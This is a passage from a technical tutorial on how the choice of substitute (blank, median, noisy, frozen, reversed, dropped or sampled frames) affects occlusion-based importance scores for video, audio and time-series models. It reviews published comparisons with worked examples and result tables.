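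Zero can be even more misleading in audio. Spectrograms often use a logarithmic scale. If the loudest sound is 0 decibels and near-silence is −80, a block of zeros is as loud as the loudest sound in the recording.

### Mean and median frames

To make a mean or median frame from a clip, the tester takes the values of each pixel over all frames and computes their mean or median. The two differ most when something passes through the picture. Suppose one pixel has the values 10, 10, 200, 10, 10 because a bright object covers it in the third frame. The median is 10, so the median frame shows the background without the object. The mean is 48, so the mean frame contains a faint ghost of it. If the model's output simply adds up the pixel's values, the scores of the five frames are:

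| Substitute | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 10 | 10 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean (48) | −38 | −38 | 152 | −38 | −38 |
| Median (10) | 0 | 0 | 190 | 0 | 0 |

Frame 3 scores highest with all three substitutes, but only the median separates the object cleanly from the background. With the mean, the scores add up to zero, as they always do when the frames have equal weights, so some frames get negative scores only because they are darker than average.

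Now suppose the object stays longer and the values are 200, 200, 200, 10, 10. The median is 200, so the median frame contains the object. Replacing any of the first three frames changes nothing at this pixel, so all three score zero. Replacing frame 4 or 5 inserts the object where it wasn't, which gives a score of −190.

If an object covers a pixel in k of T frames, the mean lies k/T of the way from the background value to the object's value. The median is the background value if k is less than half of T and the object's value if k is more than half. If k is exactly half of T, the median is halfway between the two and, like the mean, leaves a ghost of the object.

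The median frame can be a poor substitute in the cupboard clip. If the door stands open in 10 of the 16 frames, the median frame shows an open cupboard. Replacing one of those 10 frames hardly changes the picture, so they score close to zero even if the classifier relies on the open door. The later frames, in which the door is shut, get all the importance. Before using a median frame, a tester should check whether the evidence in question is absent from it.

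A median frame may also show a scene that never occurred, because the computation treats each pixel separately. If a person stands still but waves their arms, the result can be a body without arms. The median can also produce a colour that was in none of the frames. If a pixel is pure red in one frame, pure green in the next and pure blue in the third, the median of each colour channel is zero, which makes the pixel black. The mean would make it dark grey.

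Both methods rely on a camera that doesn't move. When the camera pans, each pixel shows different parts of the room over time, so there is no fixed background to recover and the median tends to be a smear. Aligning the frames first can help if the movement is simple. When a clip contains a cut, the median mostly shows the longer shot, so using it in the shorter shot inserts a frame from the wrong scene. Computing a separate median for each shot avoids this.

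The tester can also compute the median over a whole dataset. For videos from many different places, this gives an almost featureless picture, close to a grey frame. If the background stays the same, as with a fixed surveillance camera or some video games, the median can give the empty scene, even for a clip in which an object never moves. For time series, a dataset median for each time step makes sense only if the recordings are aligned. Rezaei and Liu raise the same objection to using the training-set average of each time step when a pattern can appear early in one series and late in another.

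In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) call a substitute static if it is the same for every input and dynamic if it can differ. A dataset median is static. A clip median is dynamic, which makes scores harder to compare between clips because each clip is compared with its own median. The clip median also preserves any evidence from the setting. If the classifier recognises "closing a cupboard" partly because the scene is a kitchen, replacing a frame with the clip median doesn't test how much the kitchen contributes.

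Median frames seem to be rare in published work on explaining video models. The fills that Gaya-Morey and colleagues describe don't include one, and neither do the substitutes tested in the experiments below. The argument for median frames therefore rests on arithmetic like that above, and a direct comparison with a blank frame would be useful. Until that comparison exists, a tester who wants to use a median frame can also run a blank frame with little extra work.

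### Noisy and blurred frames

Random noise can be uniform or Gaussian. Uniform noise gives each pixel a random value from the valid range, which destroys the original picture. The Gaussian noise that Sturmfels and colleagues describe is centred on the original pixel values, so a small amount leaves the picture visible under grain. They cut off values outside the valid range, so the result becomes more like uniform noise as the amount grows.

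A single random draw has a blind spot of its own, since some pixels will happen to be close to their original values. Averaging over several draws reduces this effect but needs more runs. In a linear model, the average score over many draws approaches

wᵢ(xᵢ − average of b)

so uniform noise eventually gives the same scores as a flat frame at the middle of the range. For noise centred on the original value, without any cut-off, the average of b is xᵢ itself and every score approaches zero. Any other result comes from the network's non-linearity, and may say more about the model's sensitivity to grain than about what was in the frame. Noise also adds sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels, which are rare in ordinary pictures.

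Blur removes fine detail but leaves the layout, the main colours and large shapes, so it doesn't fully remove a frame in the sense that Covert and colleagues require. A mildly blurred frame may still show whether the cupboard is open, in which case the frame will score close to zero even if the classifier needs it. Sturmfels and colleagues note that blur favours features that differ strongly from their neighbours. Smooth areas look the same after blurring, so the test can miss their importance. To hide the door, the blur has to be about as wide as the door, but a very wide blur turns the frame into an almost flat colour.

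### Comparing substitutes against known answers

In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (2020), Mishra, Benetos and colleagues compared several of these substitutes on a network that detects singing. The network's input is a spectrogram of about 1.6 seconds, which they divided into ten segments. They replaced random selections of segments, fitted a linear model to the outputs, and took the three segments with the largest weights as the explanation.

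They tried five fills: zero, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the mean of the excerpt, and Gaussian noise scaled to match the training data. The network gave one excerpt a 0.915 probability of containing singing. For that excerpt, the top three segments were 1, 4 and 3 with zeros but 5, 7 and 8 with the mean. In seven of the eight excerpts they examined closely, no segment was in the top three for all five fills.

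Part of this disagreement was due to chance. Repeated runs with the dataset minimum often gave different explanations, so Mishra and colleagues dropped that fill. The other four fills gave more stable explanations, and larger samples of 800 and 1,000 excerpts confirmed that the choice of fill mattered. The mean and zero agreed most, while noise and zero often had no segment in common. The mean and zero could agree because the network's input is normalised, which would make zero close to an average sound level if it was inserted after normalisation. Mishra and colleagues, however, group zero with the near-silent fills.

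To find out which fill was most accurate, they built excerpts with three segments of singing and seven of instruments, and kept the 656 that the network classified correctly. They then counted how often the top three segments were the three with singing:

| Fill | All three correct | At least two correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the excerpt | About 34% | 83.7% |
| Zero | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
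| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7.2% | 62.7% |
| Picking three at random | 0.8% | 18.3% |

The last row follows from the 120 possible ways to choose three segments out of ten. All four fills did far better than chance, and three were about equally good at finding two segments. The mean was clearly better at finding all three. Near-silence did worst, perhaps because a sudden gap is unusual in a song, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

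The answer key may also be wrong, because the network may have relied on something other than the singing. The excerpts were unlike its training data because the singing segments contained voices without instruments. Mishra and colleagues recommend their procedure more than any one fill. The procedure is to list the fills that make sense for the data, then test them on examples with known answers.

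When researchers don't know which features matter, they often remove the highest-ranked ones and measure how far the output falls, but this test also needs a substitute for what it removes. Sturmfels and colleagues ran it on 1,000 photographs. Uniform noise and samples from the training data gave the best rankings by most measures, but blur did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. They didn't name a best choice. This suggests that a ranking may look better when the test uses the same substitute that produced it.

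Haug and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five tabular datasets, such as records of card transactions and emails, with four attribution methods. They removed the top-ranked features by replacing them with random noise. Uniform noise, which had done well on photographs, often did little or no better than a random choice of substitute values, and the same was true of the values farthest from the original. Constant values, blur, Gaussian noise and samples from the training data were all competitive, and none was best everywhere.

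Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise produces combinations of values that real records don't contain. Their good result for blur is weak evidence about video, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Columns in a table have no natural neighbours, so they averaged the blur over 1,000 random column orders, which brings it close to a constant.

### Replacing the whole clip or only part of it

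The same substitute can also give different results depending on how much of the input it replaces. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (Lan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that find actions in long videos and predict when each starts and ends. The detectors read short snippets of video, each already converted into a list of numbers, and the substitute is the average of these lists over the training videos.

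If this average replaces the entire video, the scores explain why the detector places the end of an action at one moment rather than where it would place the end without evidence. Lan and colleagues also replaced only the snippets just inside the predicted start or end, covering a sixth, a third or half of the action. Those scores show which nearby evidence determines the boundary, given the rest of the video.

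They checked the scores by replacing blocks of snippets with real footage from another video and correlating the summed scores of each block with the resulting shift of the boundary. For one detector on two datasets, the correlations were:

| What the average replaces when computing the scores | THUMOS14 | EPIC-KITCHENS-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole video | 0.356 | 0.136 |
| Random stretches within the action | 0.395 | 0.252 |
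| Stretches next to the boundary | 0.417 | 0.274 |

Most of the improvement came from leaving the rest of the video in place. Choosing stretches next to the boundary added only 0.022 on each dataset. A frame-replacement test already keeps the other frames, so it has this advantage. The check also favours partial replacement, because both start from an intact video. When Lan and colleagues restored blocks to a fully replaced stretch instead, the advantage almost disappeared on THUMOS14 (0.435 against 0.432), but the correlation on EPIC-KITCHENS-100 still rose from 0.256 to 0.320.

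They used real footage for these checks because replacing many snippets with the average gives the detector the same list of numbers repeatedly, a kind of input it may never have received in training.

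## Repeated, interpolated, reversed and dropped frames

A tester can also build the substitute from the clip's own frames, which avoids flat colours and static. The options are to copy a neighbouring frame, blend the neighbours, play part of the clip backwards, or close the gap and give the model a shorter clip. If the tester alters frames 3 to 6 of an eight-frame clip, the results are:

| Operation | Resulting clip | What it removes |
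|---|---|---|
| None | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | Nothing |
| Freezing from the past | 1 2 2 2 2 2 7 8 | Four pictures and the movement between them |
| Freezing from the future | 1 2 7 7 7 7 7 8 | The same |
| Freezing, half and half | 1 2 2 2 7 7 7 8 | The same |
| Interpolation | 1 2 a b c d 7 8 | Four pictures, but not the gradual change |
| Reversal | 1 2 6 5 4 3 7 8 | The order of four pictures |
| Shortening | 1 2 7 8 | Four pictures, the movement and the time it took |

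The letters stand for blends of frames 2 and 7. Frame a is 80 percent frame 2 and 20 percent frame 7, frame b is 60 percent frame 2 and 40 percent frame 7, and so on. Blending pixels like this turns a moving hand into two faint hands, one fading out while the other fades in. A trained interpolation model can instead generate one hand partway along its path.

Reversing a sequence of two or more frames keeps every original frame, so it tests only whether their order matters.

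### What freezing measures

Suppose frames 3 to 6 show a cupboard door swinging shut. Freezing from the past holds the door open until it snaps shut at frame 7. Freezing from the future shuts it at frame 3. Either way, the clip still shows an open door followed by a shut one, so the output of a classifier that only compares the beginning with the end will hardly change. Freezing also squeezes five steps of movement into one, which might affect a classifier that is sensitive to speed.

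*MoCKEFA* tries several versions of freezing. Its half-and-half fill chooses a side at random for the middle frame of an odd-sized gap. Its "late" version runs the model once with past frames and once with future frames, then averages the two outputs. The average can hide a disagreement (scores of 0.40 and 0.00 become 0.20), so reporting both scores is more informative. Only the past version is suitable for a forecasting model, because a frame copied from the future gives the model information it shouldn't have yet.

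Freezing one frame at a time measures something different from blanking it. Suppose that a model scores each frame separately and averages the eight scores. A bow is visible in frames 3 to 6, which score 4 each, and all other frames score 0, as would a black frame. The importance scores are then:

| Method | Frames 1–2 | Frame 3 | Frames 4–6 | Frame 7 | Frame 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
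| Copy of the previous frame | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Frame dropped | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

If sᵢ is the score of frame i and T is the number of frames, replacing frame i with a copy of the previous frame gives it an importance of (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁)/T. This picks out the moments when the bow appears and disappears, and gives no importance to the frames in between. Dropping the frame gives (sᵢ − s̄)/(T − 1), where s̄ is the average score, so it compares each frame with the rest of the clip. Freezing a longer window reduces the problem, but freezing cannot remove the bow if it is visible throughout the clip.

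This makes freezing better suited to questions about motion than about content. In the preprint *Kinematic Causal Attribution*, Wang (2026) uses it to study motion in point-cloud video, where each frame is a set of points in space recorded by a depth sensor. Wang freezes one region at a time, such as an arm, so that it keeps its shape but stops moving. Wang also replaces the region with a single point that follows its path, which has motion but no shape, or with a stationary point, which has neither. The motion score averages the effect of stopping the real region and the effect of stopping the moving point.

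To check the method, Wang trained models on two tasks built from the same recordings. In one task the classes differed only in how fast the right arm moved, and in the other only in how thick it was. For a convolutional network, motion received 86 percent of the arm's importance in the speed task and 30 percent in the thickness task. For a transformer, the figures were 83 and 60 percent. The scores reflect the right cue but don't isolate it completely. Wang points out that freezing the arm also changes its pose in each frame. Freezing a video frame does the same to everything that moves in it.

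Deleting the region would have been worse than leaving a stationary point, because deletion removes the region's presence along with its movement. In a controlled test, deletion made a model that used only shape appear 49 percent driven by motion.

### Learning which frames to freeze

Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, let an optimiser choose the frames. Their mask m gives each frame a number from 0 to 1, and the altered clip x′ follows from

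x′(t) = (1 − m(t)) · x(t) + m(t) · x′(t − 1)

A mask value m of 0 keeps the original frame, 1 copies the previous frame of the altered clip, and 0.5 blends the two equally. Setting m to 1 for frames 3 to 6 gives 1 2 2 2 2 2 7 8, as in the table above. Frame 1 has no predecessor, so the mask can't alter it.

The optimiser looks for the mask with the lowest loss:

L(m) = λ₁ Σ m(t) + λ₂ Σ |m(t + 1) − m(t)|^β + F(m)

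F(m) is the model's score for the chosen class on the altered clip. The first term penalises long masks, and the second penalises masks that switch on and off repeatedly. On Something-Something v2, a dataset of short clips of hand actions such as "moving something up", λ₁ is 0.01, λ₂ is 0.02 and β is 3. Extending a fully frozen stretch by one frame therefore reduces the sum only if it lowers the class score by more than 0.01. Starting a separate stretch adds a further 0.04 for its two edges.

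The search starts with a mask in the middle of the clip and takes 300 steps of gradient descent. Unlike ordinary occlusion, it needs the model's gradients. It also returns a set of frames that matter when frozen together, rather than a score for each frame.

For reversal, Mänttäri and colleagues treat every value above 0.1 as "on" and reverse each unbroken stretch of "on" frames separately. If frames 4 to 8 and 14 to 15 of a 16-frame clip are on, the model receives the frames in the order 1 2 3 8 7 6 5 4 9 10 11 12 13 15 14 16.

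Mänttäri and colleagues compared I3D, a network whose filters slide through time as well as across the picture, with a convolutional LSTM, which reads the frames in order. On 1,575 clips from 11 classes of Something-Something, the average mask covered 6.2 of the 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the LSTM. They take this as a sign that I3D responds to shorter events. However, the masks aren't equally effective, because they note that the penalty on length often kept the LSTM's masks from fully lowering the class score.

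Freezing the masked frames lowered I3D's class score by 0.20 more than reversing them did, and the LSTM's by 0.08 more. Mänttäri and colleagues conclude that the LSTM is relatively more sensitive to reversal. The evidence is rather weak, because the LSTM was less accurate and often started from lower scores, which left less room for any difference.

Freezing and reversal need separate interpretations. In a clip of someone clapping, freezing reduced I3D's score for "handclapping" from 0.999 to 0.026, while reversal left it at 0.999. A clap looks much the same in both directions, so the score under reversal does not indicate whether the model needs those frames.

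### Reversed frames in newer models

Mänttäri and colleagues also reversed whole clips and measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and missed cases on a scale from 0 to 1. On Something-Something, I3D fell from 0.43 to 0.09 and the LSTM from 0.23 to 0.05. On KTH Actions, a set of simple movements such as walking and boxing, I3D fell only from 0.86 to 0.80 and the LSTM from 0.84 to 0.78. The same kind of network can thus depend much more on frame order in one task than in another.

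Shi, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Matters*, repeated this kind of test on video language models, which answer written questions about a video. Such a model receives the frames as a row of tokens, the units a language model processes, and also receives a number for each token's position. The researchers separated these two sources of information about order. In one test, they reversed the frames' position numbers but left the frames in place. In the other, they reversed the frames and kept the original numbering. The table shows how much the probability of the correct answer changed in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points:

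| Type of question | Position numbers reversed | Frames reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −1.44 | −8.78 |
| Multiple choice | −1.76 | −15.45 |
| Choosing a matching caption | −1.13 | −10.06 |
| Captioning | −1.71 | −8.17 |

Shi and colleagues trace the difference to causal attention, which lets each token draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. Frame 4 can use information from frame 3, but not the reverse, so the order of the frames in the input matters even if their position numbers are wrong. Blocking attention between frames lowered the probability of the correct answer most when done around layer 10. Blocking attention from the question to the frames had the largest effect around layer 15. This suggests that the model first relates the frames to each other and then passes the result to the question.

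However, the probability can fall even when the model interprets the reversed clip correctly. One of their questions is whether the background changes from blue to yellow. The answer is yes for the original clip but no for the reversed one, where the background changes from yellow to blue. A model that interprets the reversed clip perfectly will therefore assign no probability to the original answer. The cupboard clip has the same problem, because it shows the opposite action when reversed.

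Shuffling frames is less likely than reversing them to create the opposite action. *Only Time Can Tell* (Sevilla Lara, 2021) uses shuffling to find the action classes for which temporal information matters, since many classes are recognisable from a single frame. But a shuffled clip, unlike ordinary video, jumps back and forth, and a classifier may react to the jumps as well as to the lost order.

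Comparing reversal with freezing helps separate the effect of a movement's direction from the effect of its presence. Wang tested the region with the highest motion score in 40 point-cloud clips. Freezing that region changed the prediction in 42 percent of clips, while reversing its path changed it in 22 percent. Those models' predictions seem to depend more often on whether a body part moves than on which way it moves.

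### Changing too much or too little

A clip full of repeated frames isn't real video, even though each frame is real. In *What Makes a Video a Video* (2018), Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues studied how much action classifiers gain from motion. Because simple ways of removing motion can lower accuracy for other reasons, they built a generator and a frame selector designed to remove motion without side effects. With these tools, they report, the estimated effect of motion fell from 25 to 6 percent on UCF101, a dataset of 101 sports and everyday actions, and from 15 to 5 percent on Kinetics. About three quarters of the apparent effect on UCF101 therefore came from how the simpler tests altered the clips.

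*MoCKEFA* reports a test that filled the clip by repeating the frames that scored highest for the predicted class. Performance dropped significantly. Price and Damen cite the study as evidence that duplicated frames can cause uncharacteristic responses. Wijayasingha, who also wrote *MoCKEFA*, suggests another explanation, that the highest-scoring frames may have been nearly identical and so added little to each other.

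A fill can also change too little. *Information leakage* occurs when the substitute carries the information the tester meant to remove, or lets the model recover it. If the bow is in frames 12 and 13, filling frame 13 with a copy of frame 12 puts the bow back in frame 13.

Both problems affect the interpretation of two preprints from October 2026, of which Wijayasingha is the sole author. In *Sufficient Frame Subsets*, Wijayasingha replaced missing frames in different ways and compared the new class probabilities with the original ones. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that is zero if the probabilities are identical. Multiplied by 10,000, the results were:

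| Fill | UCF101 | Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest earlier frame | 3.6 | 107.6 |
| Nearest later frame | 3.7 | 116.3 |
| Interpolation of pixels | 4.2 | 143.6 |
| Zeros | 10.6 | 189.7 |
| Mean of the available frames | 10.9 | 187.4 |

Freezing stayed closest to the original on both datasets. The much larger values on Something-Something may reflect its greater dependence on movement, but Wijayasingha also used a different model there (V-JEPA 2 instead of MC3-18), so the columns aren't directly comparable.

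The comparison in *MoCKEFA* points the same way. The paper removed one randomly chosen group of frames from each clip and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. On UCF101, the Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.086 with zeros and between 0.041 and 0.042 with the five versions of freezing. On Something-Something, it was 0.018 with zeros and 0.013 to 0.014 with freezing. However, the test clips favoured freezing, because the method had already reduced each clip to a few keyframes and repeated them to restore its length. The clips therefore already contained frozen stretches but no runs of zeros.

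A small divergence from the original may mean that the fill caused little disruption, but it may also mean that the fill removed very little. Wijayasingha treats closeness to the original as a point in favour of a fill, but closeness alone would favour leaving the frame unchanged. The importance score is a change in the output, so a fill that never changes the output gives every frame a score of zero.

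Other results in the preprints make the second possibility hard to dismiss. On UCF101, MC3-18 needed an average of only 1.1 frames per clip to stay within 10 percent of its original probability, with the rest of the clip frozen. Its accuracy was 0.84, against 0.85 on the full clips. The high accuracy is partly a result of the search, which chooses frames that preserve the prediction. But if one still picture is enough for a model to classify a clip, a neighbouring frame will often contain the information it needs. *MoCKEFA* reports that another model kept the same top answer for 98 percent of UCF101 clips after the method reduced them to an average of between four and five keyframes. On Something-Something, the figure was about 90 percent with six or seven keyframes.

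Wijayasingha rejects interpolation in *MoCKEFA* because it can leak the information that the tester removed. If the tester removes a frame in which a ball is in flight, for example, a good interpolation tool can restore the positions of the ball and the thrower's hand from the frames on either side. But a perfect interpolation tool would also leave the prediction almost unchanged, so it would come first in a comparison based on closeness to the original prediction. The argument against interpolation therefore undermines the standard that Wijayasingha uses to recommend freezing.

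The measured results come from interpolating pixel values, so they don't test the leakage argument. Pixel interpolation moved the predictions further than freezing did. On Something-Something, it also moved the model's internal representations slightly further than zeros did (the maximum mean discrepancy was 20.6 for interpolation, 19.9 for zeros and 12.3 for freezing from the past). This is probably because blending pixels produces ghost images instead of a plausible missing frame.

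*MoCKEFA* also considers the objection that if the model can infer a missing frame from its neighbours, the frame may deserve a low score. This seems right if the model infers the frame itself. But when a trained interpolation tool reconstructs the frame, the low score may reflect the tool's ability rather than the model's.

A fairer comparison would use frames whose importance the tester already knows. Suppose that frame A is irrelevant and frame B is decisive, and that two fills lower the probability as follows:

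| Fill | Frame A | Frame B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a neighbour | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Black frame | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The copy stays closer to the original in both cases, but the black frame distinguishes frame A from frame B far better. If the copy had lowered the probability by 0.35 for frame B, it would have been the better choice, because it would have removed the evidence in frame B with less disruption for frame A. Averages over randomly chosen frames, like those in the preprints, don't show which of these situations holds.

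### Giving the model a shorter clip

Price and Damen avoid fills by using a model that accepts different numbers of frames. They first convert each frame into a list of features. They then train a set of small networks on these features, one for single frames, one for pairs, and so on up to eight frames. If fˢ is the network for s frames, the combined output for a clip X is

F(X) = average over s of [average of fˢ over all selections of s frames from X]

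Each selection keeps its s frames in their original order, and s runs from 1 to 8, or to the clip length if that is shorter. If the tester drops frame 3 from a four-frame clip, for example, the model averages its outputs for the single frames 1, 2 and 4, averages its outputs for the pairs 1–2, 1–4 and 2–4, and computes one output for all three frames together. The final output is the average of these three numbers. A 16-frame clip needs only eight small networks.

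Dropping a frame adds no false picture but changes the timing. If frames 3 to 6 are dropped, leaving the clip 1 2 7 8, the movement from frame 2 to frame 7 takes as long as an ordinary step between frames. To calculate Shapley values, Price and Damen also need a score for each class when the clip is empty, and they use the frequency of that class in the training data. Leave-one-out doesn't need these scores because it never removes every frame.

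Wijayasingha objects that the scores explain the combined model instead of the original model. Building the combined model also takes extra training. Wijayasingha's objection is strong if the original model has a fixed input length and is the one people actually use. An experiment in *Sufficient Frame Subsets* suggests that explanations don't always carry over, even between similar models. MC3-18's accuracy fell considerably when it received only the frames that R3D-18 had needed, while the transfer in the other direction caused only a modest drop.

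There are two good replies. First, Price and Damen point out that they use the same networks to classify videos and to explain the classifications, so someone who adopts the combined model for both purposes gets an explanation of the model that classified the video. Second, some models need no modification. The Temporal Relational Network, which they mainly study, already combines selections of different sizes, and a model that averages the scores of separate frames or short clips can average fewer of them.

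A tester who builds a combined model only to explain another model should at least check that the two give similar probabilities on full clips, though models can give the same answer while relying on different frames.

Video language models can often take a shorter sequence of frames without modification. The position numbers of the remaining frames probably matter little, because Shi and colleagues found that shuffling the video's position numbers in the first layer changed the probability of the correct answer by about 0.1 percentage points or less. Merging matters more, because dropping a single frame can change which of the others the model combines. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-VL merged the eight sampled frames into four. It is therefore safer to drop a whole merged group.

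## Substitutes sampled from the data or learned

Filling the gap with a black frame, a median frame or a copy of a neighbouring frame makes the score depend on that one picture. A tester can instead fill the gap many times with different plausible frames and average the model's outputs. The score then estimates how much the output depends on what was originally in the gap.

### Marginal and conditional sampling

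Let x_S be the frames that the tester replaces and x_R the frames that stay. There are two main ways to draw a substitute b:

- Marginal sampling: b ~ p(x_S), a draw from the dataset that ignores the rest of the clip.
- Conditional sampling: b ~ p(x_S | x_R), a draw from what could plausibly fill the gap, given the rest of the clip.

With L draws, b₁ to b_L, the importance score is

I(S) = f(x) − (1/L) · Σ f(x(S←bₗ))

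Suppose the classifier gives the original clip a probability of 0.90 for "closing a cupboard", and three sampled substitutes for frame 9 give 0.85, 0.20 and 0.75. Their average is 0.60, so frame 9 scores 0.30. This score generally differs from the one you would get by running the model once on the average of the three substitute frames. Averaging the outputs can also hide large effects. If the original probability is 0.50 and two substitutes give 0.10 and 0.90, the score is zero even though each substitute changed the output by 0.40, so the spread is worth reporting too.

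Marginal sampling needs only a dataset. The tester replaces frame 9 with frame 9 from another clip, chosen at random. To replace a window, the tester copies the whole window from one clip so that the new frames fit each other. They may not fit the surrounding frames, though, and a swimming pool may appear partway through a kitchen clip. Conditional sampling would show the same kitchen with the door at various angles, but it requires a model of how such clips usually continue. As Sarpong and Commey note, marginal and conditional values agree only when the features are independent of each other, and neighbouring video frames are far from independent.

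### Prediction difference analysis

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed this kind of averaging in 2008 for one feature at a time. Their formula called for conditional sampling, but they approximated it with marginal sampling because the conditional distribution was too hard to model. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, made conditional sampling feasible for pictures by assuming that a pixel depends mainly on its close surroundings, in the same way everywhere in the picture. Their procedure has four steps:

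1. Choose a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and a larger patch of 14 by 14 pixels around it.
2. Draw new values for the inner patch given the 96 pixels of the surrounding border, using a multivariate normal distribution.
3. Run the classifier on ten such draws and average the probability of the chosen class.
4. Compare this average with the original probability, move the patch, and repeat. Each pixel's final score is the average over all the patches that contained it.

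The comparison uses the odds of the class, p/(1 − p), on a logarithmic scale:

WE = log₂ odds(original probability) − log₂ odds(average probability)

WE stands for "weight of evidence". In the cupboard example, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5, a factor of 6, so frame 9 has a weight of evidence of about 2.6 bits. Like a score based on logits, this measure doesn't saturate. The odds are infinite at a probability of 1, so the method first moves all probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1.

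On photographs, conditional sampling gave maps more concentrated on the object than marginal sampling did. In a picture of a saxophone, marginal sampling marked as important some pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, which Zintgraf and colleagues see as a fault of the method. They explain that under conditional sampling, a pixel scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings.

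The second condition depends on the picture, not the classifier, so a tidier map doesn't show that the classifier ignores the predictable pixels. The comparison also rests on inspecting a few pictures for which the correct map isn't known. In video, most of a frame can be predicted from the frames on either side, so the second condition would lower nearly every score.

### FIT and WinIT

In a medical time series, each time step contains several measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and the model updates its prediction after every step. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) introduced FIT, short for "Feature Importance in Time", which measures how much of each update a given measurement explains. FIT keeps that measurement and the entire past, and replaces all the other measurements at the current step with samples from a recurrent generator,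 a network trained to predict the next step. The samples are conditional on the past and the measurement that stays.

The score compares two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

I(S, t) = KL(new prediction ‖ previous prediction) − KL(new prediction ‖ prediction with only S known at step t)

Suppose the predicted probability of death rises from 0.20 to 0.80 in one step. If the model would have predicted 0.70 with only the new blood pressure, FIT gives blood pressure a score of 0.81 out of a possible 0.83. If it would have predicted 0.25 with only the new heart rate, heart rate scores 0.17. A measurement that would have lowered the probability to 0.10 on its own scores −0.53. FIT is therefore closer to a test of sufficiency than to leave-one-out, because it measures the effect of one new measurement without the others.

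WinIT ("Windowed Feature Importance in Time") deals with delayed effects. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, point out that removing a single value removes little if later values of the same measurement contain the same information. WinIT therefore removes whole stretches and subtracts one effect from another:

I(S, a, b) = i(S, from a to b) − i(S, from a + 1 to b)

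Here i is the change in the prediction at step b when a generator replaces measurement S over the stretch. Suppose a spike at step 5 raises the prediction at step 7. Replacing steps 5 to 7 changes the prediction by 0.80, and replacing steps 6 and 7 changes it by 0.05, so step 5 scores 0.75. Replacing steps 4 to 7 also changes it by 0.80, so step 4 scores zero. If b equals a, there is nothing to subtract. The final score for step a is the average of its scores over the predictions in a window starting at a.

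WinIT's generator uses only the values before step a, so it can't reconstruct a removed spike from later values. But the subtraction favours early evidence. If steps 5 and 6 both contain the spike and either one is enough for the model, step 5 gets all the credit, because removing only step 6 doesn't change the prediction.

Leung and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with known answers. In the Spike data, the label changes to 1 as soon as a spike appears in the first of three series. In Delayed Spike it changes two steps later. In State, a hidden state determines which series affects the label. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if the method ranks all the truly important values first and close to zero for a random ranking of data with few important values:

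| Method | Substitute | Spike | Delayed Spike | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature occlusion | Uniform noise | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Augmented feature occlusion | Marginal samples | 0.944 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| FIT | Samples given the past and one new value | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| WinIT | Samples given the past | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |

The delayed spike dataset shows that good samples can't make up for comparing predictions at the wrong time. FIT uses only the prediction made at the same step as the measurement, before the label has changed. WinIT improved steeply on this dataset as its window grew to three steps, just long enough to include the delay, and levelled off after that.

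Marginal samples beat FIT on Spike here, as they did in the original experiments by Tonekaboni and colleagues (0.932 against 0.866). The figure for uniform noise is unreliable, since it was 0.894 in the original experiments but 0.187 in the later ones, with a standard deviation of 0.332 across repeated runs. On State, the answer key marks only the moments when the hidden state changes. But the relevant series influences the label at every other step too, so a method that scores it highly throughout loses points for an answer that seems defensible. FIT suits this key because it measures changes in the prediction.

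For real data, both teams used MIMIC-III, which contains hospital records of about 40,000 intensive-care patients in Boston. The model predicts death from 8 vital signs and 20 laboratory measurements. Because nobody knows which values are important, the researchers removed each patient's 50 highest-ranked values and measured the fall in AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. The FIT experiments used only patients whose predicted risk had changed sharply. In these, AUROC fell by 0.133 with FIT, 0.095 with uniform noise and 0.068 with marginal samples. When the model predicted treatments such as ventilation, the fall was smaller with FIT (0.050) than with uniform noise (0.058) or a gradient method (0.072).

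In the WinIT experiments on mortality, the fall was 0.099 for WinIT, 0.073 for FIT and 0.066 for marginal samples. Leung and colleagues overwrote each chosen value and all later values of the same measurement, which favors methods that pick early time steps. WinIT stayed ahead when they used two less drastic rules. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the substitute, because FIT and WinIT also compute the score differently from ordinary occlusion.

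### Two time steps that are always equal

A small example isolates it. Suppose that an input has two time steps whose values are always equal. Their mean is 0, both are now 1, and the model's output is simply the value of step 2. A video classifier that reads only every second frame is in a similar position when neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The scores for this input are:

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 |
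|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement, one step at a time | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional replacement, one step at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Under marginal replacement, replacing step 1 never affects the output. Replacing step 2 lowers the output from 1 to an average of 0, so step 2 scores 1. The ranking matches how the model works.

Under conditional replacement, the tester draws a value for step 2 given that step 1 is 1. The only possible draw is 1, so nothing changes and step 2 scores zero, even though it is the only step the model uses.

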